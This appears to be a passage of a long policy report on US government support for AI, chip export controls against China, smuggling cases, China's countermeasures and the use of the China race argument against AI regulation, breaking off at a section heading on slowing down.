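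The funded projects are far from a race to AGI. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 awards worth $159 million, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a digital model of an experimental fusion machine, a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. The department calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but none of them aims at superintelligence in the strict sense. On its website, the department says the "global SI race" will ultimately be a race for scientific talent, and it plans to help train 100,000 Americans over ten years.

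About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other support. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, so a gift of tokens amounts to free use of the model. AIP reported from the mission's summit in July that Google promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. Such gifts probably cost Google less than their list price, and they get scientists used to its products.

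At the same summit, the department demonstrated the platform through which about 278 teams were to use these resources, after what FedScoop (2026) described as several delays and false starts. The department is also getting new supercomputers through partnerships with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. Nvidia says the largest, Solstice, will contain 100,000 of its Blackwell chips. If each chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, Solstice will match about 250,000 H100s, roughly a twentieth of what Epoch AI projects for the New Mexico site.

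The administration asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new office of AI and quantum technology at the Energy Department, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. Senate appropriators instead proposed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work in three existing offices. AGU (2026) reported in June that the House committee supports the mission but wants more detail on costs and infrastructure. As of early December, the department was running on the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

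The same budget request would have cut the department's Office of Science by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee. The cut nearly matches what the new office would have received, so together the two proposals would have moved money towards AI and quantum technology without adding much to research. The House bill would raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But he says a lack of money is limiting Genesis, and he wants Congress to write the mission into law so that it can survive a change of president.

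IFP, a think tank that favours faster innovation, advises Congress to demand concrete goals from Genesis before backing it. This is good advice, because "double the productivity of science" is hard to measure when nobody has agreed how many papers, patents or cures would count as doubling it. Individual Genesis projects can set clearer targets. One aims to make a database of RNA structures five times larger, which anyone will be able to check.

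### The Pentagon and AGI

The Pentagon deals more directly with frontier developers. In July 2025 it announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of their models, each worth up to $200 million, and spoke of keeping a strategic advantage over adversaries. That maximum is about a thousandth of the capital spending that Google's parent, Alphabet, plans for 2026. The contracts matter more for the access they give the military and the disputes they can cause than for the money. Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude grew out of this kind of contract.

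Congress has not funded the AGI programme that the Commission proposed, but it has ordered the Pentagon to study the subject. Section 1535 of the December 2025 defence policy act required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's duties include assessing where AI is heading, analysing what adversaries are doing and meeting every quarter, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). LawAI explains that the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

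The committee could provide some of the analysis missing from the Commission's 2024 proposal, such as whether AGI would bring a decisive military advantage and whether China is trying to build it. But Lawfare points out that the act doesn't define AGI. The committee will therefore have to choose a definition, and its answer on military advantage may depend heavily on that choice.

### Shares in Intel, and perhaps in AI companies

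In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the only American company trying to manufacture the most advanced processors at home. Of the $8.9 billion it paid for the shares, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had been awarded under the 2022 CHIPS Act but had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government had already promised most of this money as subsidies, so the deal gave taxpayers a stake in return but gave Intel little new money.

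Concern about China was part of the background to the government's stake in Intel. Congress had passed the CHIPS Act largely because the United States depended on chip factories in Asia, above all in Taiwan. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump demanded that the company's chief executive resign, after a senator questioned his investments in Chinese companies. The stake gives Washington little influence over frontier AI. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, and Intel earns most of its money from ordinary processors.

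Taking stakes in AI developers would be a bigger step. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving up a 5% stake, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. No completed deal with any of the three is publicly known.

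### The proposal for an American open-weight model

The newest proposal is to build an American rival to China's open-weight models. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China listed "Build the American Alternative" first among five groups of recommendations. The committees had found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

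The committees' chairmen compare the problem to Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the two companies' equipment endangered American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because adapted copies are difficult to trace. If they are right about why the carriers kept buying, warnings about Chinese models will do little until companies have an alternative at a similar price.

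The government could give open-weight developers computing time, promise to buy services built on their models, or pay a national laboratory to train a model, although two investigative committees cannot appropriate the money for this. Any of these would be far easier than beating China to AGI, because a good, cheap model would be enough. The Action Plan recommended a market in which start-ups and researchers could buy computing time for immediate or future use, partly to encourage open models. The Wilson Center found that the government had not created this market by August 2026.

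American companies disagree about whether open models are a good idea. Nvidia, which can sell chips to everyone who runs them, leads an alliance that promotes secure open models, while Amodei has repeatedly argued that open models are inherently unsafe. The committees' evidence supports some of his concern, since the safeguards on American open models would probably be as easy to remove as those on Zhipu's. Chinese developers could also download an American model and learn from it. The case is therefore strongest for open models that are good enough for customer service and routine programming but well behind the frontier in hacking.

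### How much is public money?

The sums that officials and companies announce are not directly comparable, since some are plans, some are ceilings and some are gifts in kind.

| Measure | Amount | Whose money | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $500 billion | Private | Planned over four years |
| Genesis, companies' share | $2.5 billion | Private | Promised computing, model access and other support |
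| Genesis, agencies' share | Over $5 billion | Public | Commitments by about 15 agencies |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion | Public | Mostly subsidies promised earlier, exchanged for shares |
| Grid upgrades | About $1.9 billion | Public | Funding on offer |
| Contracts with four frontier developers | Up to $800 million | Public | Ceilings |

The public amounts add up to less than $17 billion over several years, even if none overlap. A project on the Manhattan Project's scale would spend about $134 billion in its most expensive year alone, roughly eight times as much. Most of the public money goes to chip manufacturing, electricity and scientific research. Only the defence contracts pay frontier developers directly for work with their models.

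This total leaves out the tax system, which may help the industry more than all of these programmes. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, instead of spreading much of it over several years. A profitable company that buys $100 billion of chips and servers can put off up to $21 billion in federal tax, although its later deductions will be smaller. The law applies to every industry, so it is not specific to the AI race, but few other industries are buying as much equipment.

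Washington has used most of the weaker forms of state backing on the scale from research grants to nationalisation. It has offered grants, contracts, land and permits, and it owns part of a chip company. The Genesis Mission Consortium, which had about 70 members by November, is a loose consortium whose members cooperate on science but do not share control of a frontier model. The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials, not a laboratory. None of these measures puts the leading researchers or their chips under government command, so the United States has no publicly known government-run AGI project.

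### Too generous or too small?

Some critics think the policy mainly serves the companies that are already ahead. The AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations responded to the Action Plan in July 2025 with a "People's AI Action Plan", objecting to technology and oil lobbyists writing the rules at the public's expense. The criticism applies more to the permits, federal sites and tax breaks than to the grants. Quicker approval of gigawatt data centres doesn't help small companies, which could never afford to build them. Start-ups also struggle to sell to the government. The Wilson Center notes that arranging a single contract can take twice as long as the time between a start-up's funding rounds. But companies that lease federal land are supposed to pay for their own data centres, and much of the Genesis money goes to universities and national laboratories.

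Others think the government is doing too little. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of a commission that included executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, calls for more federal research funding and a long-term national strategy. Several of those companies would probably benefit, but people with less to gain make similar complaints. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of a larger research portfolio and cannot replace the work of other science agencies. On this view, a country that cuts general research to pay for AI may have fewer scientists to use the excellent tools it builds.

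Mahmood (2026), a critic friendly to the administration, worries most about the government's shortage of technical staff. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood's brief for the America First Policy Institute, argues that CAISI has neither a basis in law nor proper funding, although only the government can fully assess what AI systems mean for national security. Federal pay is capped at about $250,000 a year, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Mahmood proposes modest remedies, including $50 million for a programme that brings technologists into agencies for a year or two. The shortage would also affect a national AGI project, because even if the labs' researchers moved to it, the government would need its own experts to supervise them. It already has trouble hiring enough people to test the models that companies build.

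## Chip export controls and China's countermeasures

The US government supports AI development to compete with China. It also tries to slow China down, mainly by keeping it from getting the best AI chips and the machines that make them.

Governments had mostly used export controls to keep particular goods out of weapons programmes. In a September 2022 speech quoted by Steinfeld (2025), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said controls could also be "a new strategic asset in the U.S. and allied toolkit", used to penalise adversaries and erode their battlefield capabilities over time. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The United States issued its first sweeping chip rules three weeks later.

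Politicians now make the case for chip export controls in terms of a race. Senator Tim Scott opened a Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026 by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

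### How the controls work

Chips are suited to export controls because only a few companies make them, they are easy to count, and, unlike algorithms, they must be physically shipped. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, David Feith calls compute China's principal chokepoint and cites an estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of the American side's.

The rules identify restricted chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Since October 2023, exporting a data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China has required a licence. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Until 2026, officials reviewed every such application under a "presumption of denial", refusing it unless the exporter could overcome their objections. The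 2023 rules applied this policy to Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

A fixed threshold encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s. After the 2023 rules restricted the H800, Nvidia designed the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but very fast memory, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them.

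American controls also reach goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign factory that uses American technology may need an American licence to sell its products to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking tools and restricted high-bandwidth memory. Washington also needs its allies, since Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the chipmaking equipment. It secured parallel commitments from Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, according to *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

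The ban on selling China ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines leaves a large gap, because most Chinese factories could still buy the older deep ultraviolet ones. China's share of ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). Many of the restrictions apply only to listed buyers, so a new factory can buy equipment before the United States and its allies agree to list it.

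### Two years of reversals

Biden's last major chip rule, the diffusion rule of January 2025, was meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, about 120 countries faced caps, and about 25 faced an embargo. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Days before that deadline, after industry and allies protested, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

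It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, so exporters were unsure which parts still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) had to issue guidance reminding them that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated.

Policy on direct sales to China also changed often. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement was also hard to defend on security grounds, because the payments did not reduce any risk the chips posed.

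In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, this time for a 25% share. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision on January 15 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Exporters must certify that Chinese sales will not delay American orders and that the buyer will screen anyone using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

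Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026. It stopped shipping them in November, according to its interim chief executive (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*).

The latest change, a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single site or to several linked ones. The limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than frontier training uses. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

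The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except in sales to qualifying American-owned buyers. The administration therefore repealed most of the diffusion rule and revived a small part of its approach in the same document. A gap may remain because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out.

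### Smuggled chips, rented chips and the Nvidia dispute

The House Select Committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* in April 2026, when renting chips was still largely unregulated. The report uses "steal" broadly, and some of the conduct it describes may have been legal. For example, ByteDance was reportedly deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. That is more than 100 times the limit in the November rule. Alibaba was also reportedly training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia.

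Other cases involve alleged crimes:

- In December 2025, prosecutors announced a guilty plea and two arrests over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Warehouse workers had relabelled the chips with a fictitious brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters.
- In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China, using dummy servers to fool auditors.
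- A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. An earlier news report put the number at several thousand.

Prosecutions show that smuggling happens but not how common it is, because they cover only smugglers who were caught. Nanos and his co-authors, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, tried to measure it with trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap does not come from smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. But units that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they were AI servers.

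Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that is about a million chips. That number falls within Epoch AI's very wide range for smuggled compute, but the estimate also relies on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long insisted that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In November 2026 he resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. He returned a few weeks later. American officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, though two of Trump's technology advisers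 have questioned that suspicion. Huang denied giving her confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

Nvidia CEO Huang was back in charge by early December, when House committees questioned him for nearly 12 hours. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). In *Willful blindness*, Curi (2026) writes that a leading House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling.

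ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Commerce did not add the company to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, officials who believed in the controls were still willing to trade enforcement for calmer relations.

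The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in its 2026 report that China was trying to evade the controls to get the most advanced chips for its "intelligentization drive", the military's programme to build AI into its operations. This undercuts Huang's past assurance that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, though attempts to get chips do not show how many the military obtained.

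### Two policies from the same race

The House Select Committee on China wants to deny China chips so that America wins the AI race. Its press release *The US Must Win the AI Race* calls the rivalry "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. But BIS also cited American leadership in AI as its reason for relaxing the H200 rules. Since both cite the same goal, appeals to winning the race don't establish which policy serves it better.

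Supporters of denying China advanced chips think an advantage in compute will lead to an advantage in AI, perhaps a permanent one if AI systems start building their own successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, counts Anthropic among them. Anthropic also argues that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too.

Supporters of selling to China think a rival that depends on American chips is weaker than one that makes its own. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and those with years of CUDA code find it hard to switch. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Sales would also pay for American research and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Huang and others who hold this view see AI that improves AI as another step in ordinary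 progress, so they think a temporary lead matters less than who supplies the world.

Some companies on both sides of the export control debate would benefit from the policy they favor. Tight controls would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and looser ones would let Nvidia sell more chips.

### What the evidence favours

The controls have probably had a large effect on Chinese compute. The Commission attributes the gap largely to them, and Chinese companies' behaviour supports this. According to the House Select Committee on China, these companies train their best models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips mostly to run finished models, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's chips were as good. However, Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that training on Chinese chips alone is possible.

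Export controls have affected China's models less than its compute. China has a fraction of America's compute, yet its best models are only months behind on most tests. Supporters of denying China chips can answer that smuggling, rented chips and distillation have kept the lag short, so nobody has yet seen what well-enforced controls would do. That is a fair point, but it also means the case for strict enforcement rests partly on a forecast.

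Forecasts of Chinese chip output differ. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and it must go through several more steps to become a working AI chip. The Select Committee cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's Ascend chips are usable, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells, and that Chinese factories will make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If these figures are right, memory currently limits output more than die production does, and Chinese output could rise sharply once domestic memory makers catch up.

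Some of Huawei's apparent progress also relied on foreign-made components. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. According to research the committee cites, all known examinations of Huawei's AI chips have found stockpiled foreign parts.

*Export Controls Backfire*, an article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the controls bought time but pushed China towards self-reliance. Some evidence supports this. Chinese chip-equipment makers' share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research that found Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with others, including Chinese ones, and that the controls cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. But Beijing adopted "Made in China 2025" seven years before the first sweeping chip controls, so it already wanted its own chips.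 The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

The argument that chip sales will keep China dependent on American suppliers assumes that China buys the chips and does not use the extra time to develop its own. Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's chip industry association, has said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Beijing is using domestic chips for less demanding work and H200s to keep its best models competitive. Under that plan, China depends on imports only until its own chips are good enough.

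China's dependence on American chips is also hard to turn into leverage. A threat to cut off supplies works best if the buyer believes they will otherwise continue, but Washington allowed sales of the H20, banned them and allowed them again within two years. AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal not to rely on American chips. Frequent changes may therefore be worse than consistently allowing or banning sales, because China gets some of the chips while knowing that supplies could stop.

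In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and proposes combining targeted restrictions with steady investment at home. But a delay might be all that matters to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

### China's countermeasures

China has leverage of its own because it refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in motors, missiles and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of magnets.

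In October 2025 China announced much broader rules that copied the American approach. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, and Beijing would review sales for use in advanced chips and military AI case by case. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended these rules for a year. In exchange, the United States suspended an export control that had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries owned 50% or more by listed companies.

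Beijing also limits what its own companies buy from America. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security risks and discouraged purchases. But in January 2026 they approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could total more than 400,000 chips. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the Commission in April that China bans American models and restricts chip purchases because it fears hidden vulnerabilities, yet still works hard to acquire American expertise, hardware and models.

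China's newest controls cover AI itself. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on model weights, training data and chip designs. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

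The draft is milder than the number 23 suggests, since most of what foreigners use today is either open-weight or online. It would matter more if Chinese labs took the lead and began keeping their best models closed, because officials would already have a legal way to decide which foreigners could have them.

### Rhodium's paths to 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm, has estimated how different American policies would change the gap between the total AI compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips abroad, but only through the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

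| Path | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column. In the table, however, American policy does not affect Chinese chipmaking, while supporters of selling chips to China say that strict controls would speed it up. If they are entirely right, and China's chipmaking grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under the transactional policy, the United States would have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, but it would leave China with a strong chip industry and much less reason to fear American controls.

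The choice then depends heavily on when AI systems begin to build their successors without human help. If that happens in 2027 or 2028, a 12-fold advantage at that moment might be very valuable. If AI keeps improving more gradually, China's independent chip industry could matter for decades.

Rhodium Group thinks the United States is more likely to pursue an inconsistent mix of strict chip controls and sales to China than to commit fully to either, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's technology advisers. China would then continue to build its own chip industry, while Washington would gain neither the full lead that strict enforcement is meant to secure nor much leverage from sales. Committing to either policy would also require the government to first stop Chinese firms from smuggling chips or renting them from unregulated suppliers, since firms that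 can do so have little reason to accept American terms.

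## The race as an argument against regulation and slowing down

In American politics, people invoke the race with China mainly to argue against regulating AI. They argue that a safety rule would slow American developers without binding Chinese ones, so China would catch up, and that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the rule prevents. This argument fails if the rule causes little delay, if the American lead is long enough to absorb the delay, or if badly controlled American AI is as dangerous as Chinese AI. People who make the argument rarely say how long a particular rule would delay American developers.

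### Who uses the argument

American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 development plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

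Sam Altman had already used a version of the argument to seek public funding. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". As of 2026, no such Chinese project is publicly known.

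OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. In May 2025, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for the American lead. Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate committee that a new agency should license such models.

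Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observed that the "beat China" message came largely from inside the industry. It quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who said the winner would build "the AI rails for the world". Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported that when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, Lehane instead stressed that AI goes beyond ordinary trade disputes.

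Officials make this argument whether they describe China as close or far behind. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast about the subject, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that America must keep its lead. In another, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". But a substantial lead should leave more room for safety rules than a narrow one.

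### Research on the race story

In his 2025 paper "The most dangerous fiction", Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh compared American talk of a race with what China says and does. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. A race needs two competitors trying to win, and he finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies. He warns that the story could become self-fulfilling.

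In April 2026 he and three co-authors published "When the chips are down", about technology companies as power brokers. One of them, the journalist Liu, based much of the Transformer article on that work. Liu's method is closer to investigative history than to statistics. In the article, Liu traces advertisements, testimony, policy submissions, donations and government appointments to examine who stood to gain each time someone invoked China.

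Liu describes two networks that used the story of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. The first included Eric Schmidt, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its members worried about AGI and seem to have influenced the Biden administration's decision to restrict China's access to chips. The second network, closer to Trump, includes Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel, and wants fewer rules and wider sales of American technology. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that one could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

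This evidence shows who used the argument and what they wanted, but not whether any decision would have been different without it. Some of these people surely believe what they say. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the organisations in the first network. The AI Now Institute reaches a similar conclusion from a different political position. It calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI firms because the story helps them win government patronage. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) adds that a two-country picture may misrepresent where AI capabilities lie because it leaves out other countries.

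Defenders of the industry reply that Beijing is also trying to influence the American debate. AEI, a conservative think tank, cites OpenAI's finding that Chinese users had generated social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, has accused lawmakers who want more regulation of falling for a Chinese propaganda campaign. But the comments may not have changed anyone's mind, and the complaint may still be true. The Trump administration has itself asked Congress to ensure that data centres do not raise household bills.

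### Federal policy and state laws

The argument has a mixed record in policy decisions. In 2024 opponents used it against California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated objection, which did not concern China, was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

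On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform had promised the revocation the previous summer, so DeepSeek's R1, released the same day, could not have prompted it. David Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Three days after the revocation, a new order made "global AI dominance" official policy.

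Congress was harder to persuade. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz defended partly as a way to stay ahead of China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried to add a ban to the annual defence policy bill that autumn but gave up in December.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy and argued that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to do that.

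In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications", and from penalising developers when other people use their models illegally. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. The framework also recommended that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI. Its recommendations would therefore probably override laws like SB 53 without replacing them with a comparable federal law.

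The framework never names China, but it says state laws must not undermine the national strategy for "global AI dominance". Its better argument is that fifty different state laws are expensive to follow. That would be true even without competition from China, and a strict national law would solve the problem as well as a weak one. Rendall and colleagues also note that the administration's repeated loosening of export controls on chips suggests it has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

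### Trump's shift in the autumn of 2026

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", as quoted in The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026).

Two weeks later Trump brought the heads of the AI companies to the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

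Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. His choice of the director of national intelligence to lead it suggests that he sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

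Trump had stopped dismissing the danger, but competition with China still limited what he would do about it. Taken literally, his November condition would allow quite a lot of regulation, because a rule that delayed American companies by two months would still leave them ahead. His statement two weeks later rules out most binding measures, regardless of how much delay they would cause.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

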